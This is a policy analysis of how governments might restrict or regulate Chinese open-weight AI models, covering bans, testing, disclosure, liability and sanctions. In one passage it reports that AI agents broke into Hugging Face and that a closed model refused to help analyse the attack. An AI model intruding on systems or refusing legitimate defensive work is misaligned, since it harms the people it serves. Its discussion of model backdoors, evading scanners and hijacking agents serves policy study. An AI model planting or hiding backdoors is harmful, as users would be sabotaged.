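Two narrower provisions did become law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which sets policy for the military and intelligence agencies. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, describes a restriction on AI "developed by" DeepSeek, its parent fund High Flyer or entities associated with the fund. This covers the weights wherever they run. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section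 6604* describes a provision on the use of the DeepSeek application and its successors on intelligence systems, with exceptions for national security and research. That provision arguably doesn't cover a self-hosted copy of the model. AGORA's editors had not yet reviewed either summary.

The No Adversarial AI Act would replace this company-by-company approach. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers in June 2025. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would publish and regularly update a list of AI made by companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Agencies would have to stop buying and using anything on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. Companies could ask to come off the list. More than a year after the bill was introduced, DHS was still acting under the 2018 act and naming one developer. A list would cover Qwen and Kimi as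 well, but it would not settle when a derivative counts as the listed model.

### Restrictions in other countries

Other governments also focused on the service. Italy's data-protection authority acted first, ordering DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 to stop processing Italian users' data. PYMNTS and Cybernews list Italy among the countries that keep DeepSeek off government devices, but the authority's order covered the whole public, restricting private users' access to the service. It did not affect anyone who ran the weights.

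South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The country's intelligence service had warned that the app collected users' typing patterns as well as their conversations. Downloads of the app also stopped for about two months while the privacy regulator examined it.

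The Czech Republic distinguished most clearly between using DeepSeek's hosted services and running its models locally. Its cybersecurity agency issued a warning in July 2025, and the government then barred DeepSeek from the state administration. The warning exempted DeepSeek's open models if an organisation runs them locally without any contact with the company's servers.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it cover downloaded weights? |
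|---|---|---|
| United States, DHS order (2026) | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Apparently, though the order does not mention self-hosting |
| United States, defence act, section 1532 | Defence Department | Yes, because it covers AI by developer |
| United States, defence act, section 6604 | Intelligence systems | Probably not, because it covers the application |
| United States, Commerce Department (2025) | The department's staff | No; it covers apps and websites |
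| Italy (2025) | DeepSeek | No; it covers the handling of users' data |
| Taiwan (2025) | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | Unclear; the stated concern was data leaving Taiwan |
| Australia (2025) | Federal government bodies | Possibly, since it covers "products" as well as apps and web services |
| South Korea (2025) | Several ministries | No; they blocked access to the service |
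| Czech Republic (2025) | State administration | No, if the model runs locally without contact with DeepSeek |

Only Italy's measure applied to the general public, and it covered just the service. Private firms in these countries can generally run R1 on their own servers, with possible exceptions for government contractors and Taiwan's critical infrastructure.

### The Hawley bill

In early 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed a bill much closer to a general ban. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit the import of AI technology and intellectual property developed or produced in China, and the export of American AI technology to China. Violating the import ban would carry the criminal penalties of American export-control law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

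The bill borrows its central idea from trade law, and the idea fits goods better than files. A customs officer can stop a shipment of network equipment. But a model can enter the country once, when it is uploaded to an American repository's servers, and every later download in the United States is then domestic. Courts would have to decide whether a person who downloads the model has imported anything, and a prison sentence could depend on the answer. Courts are reluctant to interpret an unclear criminal law against the accused.

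The phrase "developed or produced" in China raises a second problem. Cursor made Composer 2 in the United States from Moonshot's weights, and DeepSeek made some of its small models in China from Meta's weights. A strict reading would cover both, while a looser one would let any American company avoid the ban with a short round of fine-tuning.

Congress could make the bill more workable by replacing "import" with "offer, host or use for commercial purposes", setting civil fines in place of prison, and defining a derivative. But those changes would also turn the bill into a regulation of American companies, which needs a different justification from a border control.

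### The Commerce Department's powers

The executive branch may not need a new law to restrict foreign models. Executive Order 13873 of May 2019 declared a national emergency over foreign technology in American communications networks. It let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions that involve technology from a foreign adversary and pose an unacceptable risk. The order's definition of a transaction includes the purchase, import or "use" of a technology. The White House's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026) extended the emergency for another year.

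Commerce has used this power against a company and against a class of products. In June 2024 it barred the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from selling software in the United States and, from that September, from supplying updates to existing customers. The case began much like DeepSeek's, when DHS ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products in 2017. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the 2018 act to that directive and predicts that orders under the act will prompt further scrutiny from Commerce.

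Kaspersky was easier to ban than an open-weight model. It was a single seller with paying customers, and its software needed constant updates, so a ban on sales and updates soon made the product useless, even though Commerce did not penalise people who kept using it. DeepSeek gives its weights away, and a downloaded copy works just as well without further contact with the company. The Kaspersky ban was also partly a response to the software's deep access to customers' computers and its ability to receive new instructions from Moscow. DeepSeek's online service would justify a similar worry, but the company can't send new instructions to downloaded weights.

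The second precedent is the connected-vehicle rule of January 2025. It bans certain Chinese and Russian software in cars from model year 2027 and hardware from model year 2030, and it makes manufacturers and importers declare that they comply. The rule shows that the Commerce Department can regulate a component hidden inside an American product, which is the situation with Composer 2. The rule works because there are few car makers and each already keeps detailed records of its suppliers.

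The vehicle rule also exempts open-source software whose human-readable source code is available in full, unless someone has modified it for proprietary use without sharing the result. Commerce thus treated code that anyone can inspect differently. Open weights fit this exemption badly because an outsider can read every number without learning what the model will do. A rule on models would therefore need to address open weights separately.

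Under the Berman Amendment, the president can't use the emergency law behind these powers to block the import or export of "informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this limit when they stopped the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A company that hosts Qwen could argue that a published file of weights is informational material. Commerce could answer that a model is a working tool, much like Kaspersky's software. The limit doesn't apply to Congress, so a new statute would avoid it.

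Some reports have discussed a different Commerce power, the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign companies. Listing Alibaba would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not by itself forbid Americans from downloading Qwen. The newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not listed any developer of Chinese open-weight models over distillation and was relying on narrower measures such as procurement limits.

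### Free speech and published code

The First Amendment's protection of speech covers some computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The next year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but allowed a ban on posting a program that broke DVD copy protection, because the ban targeted what the program did.

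Weights are harder to classify than either program, since nobody reads them to learn an idea. A court might treat them as a machine made of numbers rather than speech. But researchers publish, study and modify weights, and a model's output is text that people read. DeepSeek, as a foreign company abroad, has no First Amendment rights. Any legal challenge would probably come from American researchers, hosts and repositories, who could also rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad.

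Supporters of a ban have a strong precedent. In January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. The law met this test because TikTok collected data on 170 million American users, and China might use that data to spy on them.

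That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app and API almost directly. It helps much less against a self-hosted model, which sends no data to China, so the government would have to rely on one of two other interests. The first is preventing sabotage through backdoors. This interest is unrelated to speech, but the government would need evidence that the danger is real, and no public test has found a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model. The second is preventing propaganda. A law with that purpose would target the content of the model's answers, and courts would apply a much stricter test that few laws pass. Lawmakers therefore make a ban harder to defend when they call the models a vehicle for Communist Party views.

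A judge might still defer to the government, as judges often do on national security, and the classified annex to the House committees' report might persuade a court that can read it. A narrower law would be easier to defend. For example, a ban on Chinese models in power station control systems would restrict very little speech and would cover the setting where sabotage would do the most harm.

### Copies, derivatives and hosts abroad

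At one byte per weight, R1 fits on a one-terabyte drive. Copies of Chinese models and their many derivatives are already on private servers and on repositories outside the United States, such as ModelScope. A ban could make American repositories delete the files, but it could not remove copies people had already downloaded, and anyone could download a new one from a site abroad.

The derivatives force a decision about where the ban stops. Legislators could choose among several tests:

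- **Any Chinese ancestor.** This would cover Composer 2.5, despite Cursor's own heavy training, along with thousands of small research models. It is simple to state, but a company that bought a model from someone else may not know the ancestry.
- **A threshold for further training.** This would exempt heavily modified models. The threshold would not match the risk, since a planted backdoor can survive reinforcement learning almost unchanged.
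- **Training on a Chinese model's outputs.** This would cover Thinking Machines' Inkling, because Kimi generated some of its early training data. Few developers keep complete records of where every synthetic example came from.

Unlike the outside investigators who traced Composer 2, a regulator could demand training records under oath. Ancestry tests wrongly identify some models, but a regulator could use them to decide which companies to question and then rely on the companies' documents. If false statements carried a penalty, most large companies would probably tell the truth.

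A ban could also miss foreign hosts. If a law stopped only American hosts from offering Kimi, an American start-up could send its requests to a host in Singapore or to Moonshot itself. If the start-up had been using an American host, the badly aimed ban could thus increase the simplest risk, which is that data leaves the country. The law could forbid customers to buy the service too, but a customer that reaches models through a gateway may not know which model it is using or in which country it runs. An American company could have a European subsidiary run Qwen there and return only the finished work.

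### Who would have to comply

The argument that a ban could work depends on who uses the large models. Most downloads are of small models, but one the size of R1 needs a server with several expensive processors, so in practice companies run it in data centres or rent it from a host. A law that bound cloud providers, hosts, repositories and companies above a certain size would therefore affect much of the serious commercial use without policing individuals. The Kaspersky ban worked this way, with the US Commerce Department leaving private users alone, and the company closed its American business within weeks.

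Large companies also respond before the law requires them to. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, although no rule required it. Once a ban existed, stock-exchange rules, insurers and customers' contracts would add pressure, since a listed company would be unlikely to risk a federal penalty to save money on a chatbot.

This argument is convincing for commercial use, and it weakens the objection that copies are already in circulation. But a ban would do little to stop attackers who use Chinese models, because criminals would ignore it. It would also be hard to enforce for smaller models, which a programmer can install on an ordinary laptop without telling anyone. The House committees found current use hard to track even among companies that were free to admit it. After a ban, employees who kept using such a model would have a reason to hide it,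 so their employer could no longer check the model's hash, limit its permissions or record which code it wrote.

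## What would testing, disclosure and liability rules achieve?

Testing rules would catch ordinary weaknesses, such as an agent's tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email, but could miss a carefully made backdoor. Disclosure rules would mainly help people find out whether a newly discovered fault affects them. Liability would push hosts to look for faults they can detect. As of early December 2026, the US government had made none of these binding on private firms that do no government work.

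Congress would have to pass the stronger versions. Bills that have not become law when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls the shape of their effort on AI unclear. The two Republicans who led the House investigation into Chinese models will lose their chairmanships in January. The president could act sooner, but his executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only voluntary testing of advanced models. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

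Suppose a company in Ohio called Calder sells software that answers billing questions. Calder fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models on old support tickets and runs it on servers rented from an American cloud company. The model can look up a customer's account and issue refunds of up to $50. Calder's clients include a hotel chain, an electricity company and a federal agency. No data goes to Alibaba, but Calder is still exposed to the other four routes of harm: malicious files, a backdoor, unintended weaknesses and a tampered copy.

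| Measure | Who must act | Authority | Routes of harm it reduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access only after tests, for all models | Developers, and a federal body or approved auditors | Needs a new law | Unintended weaknesses, if the tests cover them | Well-made backdoors; derivatives that nobody submits |
| Published tests, then standards, then restrictions | CAISI, then the Commerce Department | Existing powers for voluntary standards, and probably for restrictions | Weaknesses and slant; data sent to the developer, if Commerce restricts foreign services | Well-made backdoors; firms that ignore voluntary standards |
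| CAISI tests before federal purchases | Agencies and their suppliers | Purchasing rules and contracts | Weaknesses and slant, in government systems | Everyone who doesn't sell to the government |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Companies that use them | Unsettled | None directly | Where the model runs and what it is allowed to do |
| AI bill of materials | Software suppliers | Contracts for federal suppliers; a new law for others | Tampered copies, if the list includes hashes; speeds up the response to any known fault | Undiscovered faults and false entries |
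| Duties and liability for hosts | American hosts | Voluntary guidance now; courts or a new law for liability | Malicious files, tampered copies, some weaknesses | Backdoors that no reasonable check would find; self-hosted models |
| Official warnings | CISA, the NSA, the FBI, the Commerce Department | Existing powers | Any route that the warning describes precisely | Firms that ignore it |
| Limits in critical infrastructure | Operators and their suppliers | Uneven powers of sector regulators; a new law for a general rule | Backdoors and weaknesses, where they would do most damage | Code that a Chinese model wrote elsewhere |
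| Sanctions and listings | The Treasury and the Commerce Department | Existing powers | Data sent to the developer, if Americans may no longer buy its service | Copies already downloaded |

### Tests as a condition of sale

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes the same rule for every capable model, American or Chinese. A model could enter the American market only after passing an assessment, and regulators could withdraw it if later testing found a flaw.

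Several bodies could do the testing. The draft Great American AI Act, a House bill, would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a similar plan in which a neutral technical body would write the standards. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA). Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Two senators, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds, also want mandatory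 standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

These plans mostly address dangers other than backdoors. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes testing for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control, and the Gottheimer bill covers serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Such tests measure what someone could do to others with the model, or what the model might do on its own. A model that left a security check out of one customer's code could pass them all. Testing whether an open-weight model refuses harmful requests also provides little evidence about misuse, because anyone can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing power, as the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026)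 point out.

It is also unclear who would submit a Chinese model. CAISI can download the weights and test them without the developer's help, as it has done with DeepSeek's. But the Gottheimer bill also requires information about training and safety tests, which Moonshot might refuse to provide and an American host would not have. The regulator would then have to either keep the model out, which would turn an equal rule into a ban on developers that don't cooperate, or ask less of Chinese developers than of American ones. *Regulate, Don't Ban* answers that China already requires every developer, foreign or domestic, to submit models to its internet regulator. That makes the American requirement easier to defend but doesn't give Moonshot a new reason to comply.

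Derivatives also complicate testing because a pass applies to only one file, and Calder's fine-tuned model is a different file from the Qwen model that Alibaba published. The Gottheimer bill would require a new review after "substantial modifications". If only one in 100 of Qwen's more than 113,000 derivatives needed a 30-day review, and testers could handle 20 at once, the reviews would take more than four and a half years. Lawmakers would almost certainly exempt small models and light modifications, even though a light modification is enough to add a backdoor. That exemption would probably cover Calder. At most, Calder would have to start from an approved version of Qwen and keep a tested replacement ready in case the regulator withdrew approval.

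The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects to any system of government approval and prefers voluntary frameworks. It argues that one administration might begin by requiring safeguards against cyber weapons, and a later one might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. A law that limited the tests to listed subjects would reduce this danger, though Congress could extend the list.

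### Published results first, restrictions later

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends gathering evidence before imposing restrictions, arguing that a ban without published findings looks arbitrary to companies and allies. CAISI would test each important Chinese model, publish the results, and then write standards with American developers. The Commerce Department could use the test results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.

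CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which can issue guidelines but cannot make them binding. An October 2026 document uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Contracts, however, can make NIST's guidelines binding. SP 800-171, its guide to protecting sensitive government information, began as advice and is now a condition for defence contractors.

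Testing can be quick, but officials don't always publish the results. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the findings went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department. The American and British testing bodies later assessed Kimi K3 within days. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants Commerce to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release of an advanced Chinese system (CNAS 2026). Three days is enough time to measure a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks and hijacking, but not to search it for a backdoor, as Jane Street's contest showed.

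*Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing at CAISI. It also proposes joint assessments with allied governments, which would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the findings as protectionism. That proposal fits the House report's fifth group of recommendations, "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies".

The article predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing such standards, but the result would depend on where the government sets the limits. If it allowed hostile instructions to succeed in at most 10 percent of attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have failed in Gray Swan's tests, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL would have failed by a wider margin. The article also proposes measuring a model's ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Voluntary guidance could include that measure, but a binding limit on political content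 would face strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and the James Madison Institute's objection.

Under voluntary standards, Calder would have no obligation to the government, but the hotel chain's auditors might ask for its test results. Calder would have to run the published hijacking tests on its own fine-tuned version of Qwen, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. It would have to replace Qwen if Commerce later restricted Alibaba's models by name, but might be able to keep it for the hotels if the restriction applied only to certain uses.

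### Federal purchasing

Testing could first become binding through government contracts, because agencies can set conditions on what they buy. The main proposals in Congress instead restrict models by origin. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill was still with the House Oversight Committee in November. Mint reports that the House report recommends a similar ban covering federal systems and work on federal contracts. According to Smalley, it also recommends a standard for where models come from.

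Agencies need some check at this stage. In September 2026 Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help visitors search proposed regulations. Asking where the model came from would have been enough to reveal this. Testing the product would instead show whether a visitor could make the model mislead other users or reveal data.

Under the FIREWALL Act, Calder would lose the federal agency as a client or have to maintain a second product built on another model. The House report's wording on contract work might also cover an employee who used Qwen to draft the agency's monthly report. With CAISI tests, Calder could submit its fine-tuned model, fix the weaknesses CAISI found and keep the contract. A rule based on origin is easier to apply and accounts for backdoors that tests miss, but it would also allow an American model that is easier to hijack than a banned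 one.

### What a passed test proves about backdoors

No test can certify that a model has no backdoor, and a backdoored one can pass leading safety benchmarks, as War on the Rocks points out. Simple statistics show why. Suppose a tester sends n prompts and sees no failure. The highest failure rate q that still fits this result, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

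After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the tester can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 prompts. But this applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. An attacker picks a trigger that the tester is very unlikely to send, so the measured failure rate can be zero even if the trigger works every time the attacker uses it.

Scanners have found unknown backdoor triggers only in models much smaller than Kimi K3, so *Test, Standardize, Restrict* is too optimistic when it lists the presence of backdoors among the things testers can measure, next to jailbreaks and hijacking.

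Supporters of testing can reply that it still makes a backdoor harder to plant, though how much harder depends on the attacker. An outsider who poisons web pages can't practise evading a published scanner, but a developer can, and well-prepared attackers evaded Khilar's method. A published test is therefore only a small obstacle to a developer, the attacker that worries governments most. CAISI could keep some of its methods secret, but then a developer could not check how CAISI had reached an accusation. This matters less if the scanner finds the backdoor's trigger, since anyone with the weights can try it.

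Time favours the testers, because researchers can scan old files again with better methods. If each backdoored release had a chance d of exposure, independent of the others, the chance of at least one exposure in m releases would be

$$1-(1-d)^m$$

If a backdoor in any one release had a 5 percent chance of being exposed, a developer that planted one in each of 12 releases would have a 46 percent chance of being exposed at least once. Exposure would probably lose it foreign customers for all its products. A state that needed a backdoor in only one release would face a 5 percent chance of exposure, and might well accept that.

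Tests do far more against ordinary weaknesses than against backdoors, because the tester supplies the attack and knows what failure looks like. A rule that set a limit on hijacking would have forced somebody to deal with the weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's agents, whether or not any Chinese model contains a backdoor. That is reason enough to test, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that the developer is honest. If Calder removed the $50 limit on refunds after a good result, the test would have made its customers less safe.

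### Public notices and bills of materials

In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Under the plan, companies such as Airbnb would post the information on their websites. Reuters described it as a way to "name and shame" companies without imposing new restrictions. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed it as "an important step".

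A notice by itself blocks none of the five routes of harm. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Qwen through American providers. If it disclosed only that it uses Qwen, some readers would assume that Alibaba receives their messages. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* calls labels meaningless unless the public can also see test results. A useful notice would name the model version and the company that runs it, and describe what the model can do with a customer's account.

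The wording would also matter in court. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a rule that made meat sellers name the countries where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The next year it struck down a requirement that companies describe some products as not found to be "conflict free", a phrase about minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours. The judges objected to making companies publish a moral judgement on their own goods. A notice that Calder uses "a model developed by Alibaba, in China" resembles the meat label, but one that called the model a security risk would be harder to defend.

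A disclosure rule would require Calder to add a line to its website, and might require its clients to do the same. The rule would need to define when a derivative model counts as Chinese, which is also a problem for every ban.

An AI bill of materials goes to customers, not the public, and contains more detail. The House report recommends one, and its second group of recommendations is titled "Know What Is Running". A NIST workshop with more than 400 participants reached a similar view in May. Its report stresses detailed records of deployed models, data sources and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If researchers found a backdoor in one version of Qwen, Calder's clients could search their bills of materials for that version the same day.

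The requirement would also close a gap in the DHS order on DeepSeek, which only requires a contractor to search the information it already has. Calder would record the Qwen version, its hash, the support tickets used for fine-tuning and any contractor that compressed the model. This would take a small company perhaps a few days, plus a few hours after each update. Of all the measures, this one achieves the most for the effort involved, although a dishonest supplier could still leave Qwen off the list.

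### Duties and liability for hosts

A host serves one model to many customers, so it can check the file once for all of them. American hosts currently promise little. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. In its documentation, Microsoft now describes models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, as not "evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves customers to assess the risk. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department write best practices for cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers. The NIST workshop called for contracts that state more clearly what each supplier must do and when it must report an incident.

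Liability has received less attention, although it would give these practices more force. Today Calder would struggle to recover a loss from anyone. The licence on its Qwen model disclaims warranties, the cloud company's contract probably does the same, and a judgement against Alibaba would be hard to collect. Congress or the states could make hosts responsible for losses that reasonable care would have prevented. American judges sometimes weigh the burden of a precaution, B, against the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is careless if

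$$B < P \times L$$

A hash check costs almost nothing, so a host that served a tampered file would clearly be at fault. In an illustrative case, a scan for backdoors costs $50,000 and detects half of them, one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a backdoor would cost a customer $20 million. The scan would save one customer an average of $10,000, which is less than its price, but it would save a host's 100 customers an average of $1 million in total. A duty to scan therefore makes more sense for a host than for a single customer such as Calder.

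Under a negligence rule, a host that scanned the model and found nothing would have taken reasonable care, so a customer harmed by a hidden backdoor would get no compensation. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, would compensate that customer. It might also lead hosts to drop Chinese models, because a host earns little from a cheap model and could owe millions if the model caused harm. Some customers would then download the weights and run the model themselves, without a host's checks, or turn to a host abroad.

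The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is a partial comparison. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that builds a free open-source component into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that component. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so a hotel chain that lost money through a bad refund system could not claim under it.

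A duty on American hosts might not cover Calder. The cloud company that rents processors to Calder may not know which model is running on them. If lawmakers counted Calder as a host because it sells the model's answers, it would have to check the original file, refuse unsafe formats and tell clients about incidents.

Incident reports also need consistent definitions. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance for incidents in which an AI agent does something nobody instructed it to do. According to the National Law Review, the guidance treats a deliberately backdoored model's actions as instructed, so a backdoor would not count as the primary cause of such an incident. A host that reported only these incidents would leave out those caused mainly by backdoors, which matter most for sabotage.

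### Official warnings

Agencies can warn the public without new powers. The House report groups its recommendations on this under "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses", and CNAS wants CISA to issue alerts on advanced Chinese systems. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Regulate, Don't Ban* reports that officials also considered warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and informal pressure through hostile congressional hearings.

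A vague warning can stop lawful use without the safeguards that come with a rule. A company can comply with a rule or challenge it in court, but a warning that Chinese models "may" be dangerous sets no limit that a company could meet, and it never expires. A manager who keeps using Qwen saves the company some money but takes the blame if anything goes wrong, so dropping the model is safer for the manager even if the risk is tiny. Cursor cited "geopolitical risk", not a technical fault, as its reason for considering a move away from Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a letter in which the chairmen of the two House committees acknowledged that companies may choose these models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

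Official pressure can also be unlawful. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a lawsuit proceed against a New York financial regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop a gun-rights group because of its views. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. The precedent offers companies only partial protection, because a company would have to show that its use of a model was a form of speech.

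Agencies sometimes know things they can't publish, and a warning can reach companies within days, while a rule takes months or years. These are good arguments for warnings that companies can act on. CAISI's hijacking results named the model and described the attack, so a reader could respond by limiting an agent's permissions.

Calder would have no legal duty to change anything after a warning. Its electricity client might still demand a different model, and Calder might switch to Nvidia's Nemotron, which did worse than Kimi in Gray Swan's test. A warning based on origin could therefore leave the client with a weaker system.

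### Limits in critical infrastructure

The House report recommends removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to Yeni Şafak. In early December this was still a recommendation. Of the restrictions on private firms, it has the strongest security case because it covers the places where a single triggered payload could do the most damage. It also leaves most commercial use alone.

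Regulators' powers differ by sector. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid, and some already cover suppliers. Water systems have much weaker supervision. In October 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a memorandum that told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, after several states and water associations sued. A rule for every sector would need an act of Congress.

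The rule's scope would depend on how "sensitive function" is defined. One workable test is whether the model's output can change a physical process, or the security settings of a system that controls one, before a person checks it. That test would cover a model that opens valves, but not one that drafts press releases or Calder's billing assistant, so Calder would not have to change anything. If regulators also counted access to customers' personal data as sensitive, Calder would have to replace Qwen for the electricity company or stop the model from looking up accounts.

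The limit would not cover code written elsewhere. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. Control software could reach the electricity company in the same way, and testing and reviewing the code would protect the company better than asking who or what wrote it.

### Sanctions and listings

Sanctions would punish developers without regulating their American users. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that steal intellectual property through distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denies this, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks open models, argued that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence. Reuters reported in November that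 officials had so far stopped short of punitive action against Chinese AI companies. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes sending such disputes to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports that infringe intellectual property.

Putting a developer on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, has little effect on downloaded models. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025, but the company continued to publish models. NIST has since identified one of them as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date, according to the House report. Americans may still use Z.ai's models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the attack with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers because a closed American model had refused to help.

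Treasury sanctions are stronger, since they generally forbid Americans to deal with the target or its property. It is uncertain whether a free file counts as property. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain programs used by Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, because nobody could own or control them. A company that publishes weights keeps any copyright it has in them, so it has a weaker argument that they can't be sanctioned.

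The effect of sanctions would depend on the model's licence. Kimi K3's terms require companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once their annual revenue exceeds $20 million. Sanctions on Moonshot would make such an agreement illegal, so large American hosts would have to stop offering K3. Calder's version of Qwen requires no agreement or payment, so if the Treasury sanctioned Alibaba, Calder could probably keep running its existing copy, though its bank and clients might insist that it stop. Sanctioning Alibaba would be a much bigger step than sanctioning a start-up like Moonshot, because it would also affect a worldwide retail and cloud business with American shareholders.

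## Does dependence on foreign models create leverage, and would domestic ones remove it?

Dependence on Chinese models gives China some leverage over companies that need each new version, but little over those that can keep using the version they have. Strong American open-weight models would remove most of that leverage over American companies. They would also lower the risk of a backdoor ordered by Beijing, but not the risk from outsiders who poison web text or tamper with copies of the models.

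Dependence on a foreign supplier can do harm even when the model has no backdoor or other flaw, because the supplier can stop providing something its customers need. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, points out that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage. Sharma thinks Huawei's power came from customers having to return to it as their supplier.

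### What a supplier can withhold

Nobody can recall a downloaded model. Its developer can withhold later versions, attach stricter terms to them, close its online service or stop fixing faults. A customer who faces such a threat can give in, switch to another model or stay with the copy it has. The most the customer should pay to avoid the threat, L, is the cost of the cheaper way out:

$$L = \min(S + E,\; G)$$

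- S is the one-off cost of switching.
- E is the extra cost of running the replacement, including any loss of quality.
- G is what the customer loses by staying on the old version.

Suppose that switching takes six engineers six months at $20,000 a month each, and that the replacement costs $30,000 a month more to run. Over a year, the switching cost S plus the extra running cost E comes to $1.08 million. If the company uses the model to count stock and loses $5,000 a month by missing improvements, its loss G is only $60,000, so it keeps the old version and the threat creates almost no leverage. If the model is part of a coding product that loses $200,000 a month in sales as rivals improve, G is $2.4 million and the company switches. A customer of the developer's online service has no old copy to keep using, so its G is the value of everything the model did.

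### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 entries to the country's catalogue of controlled technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a Chinese state media report, lists 23 entries for AI, 12 for solar power and five for biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the technologies and require a licence for the other 26.

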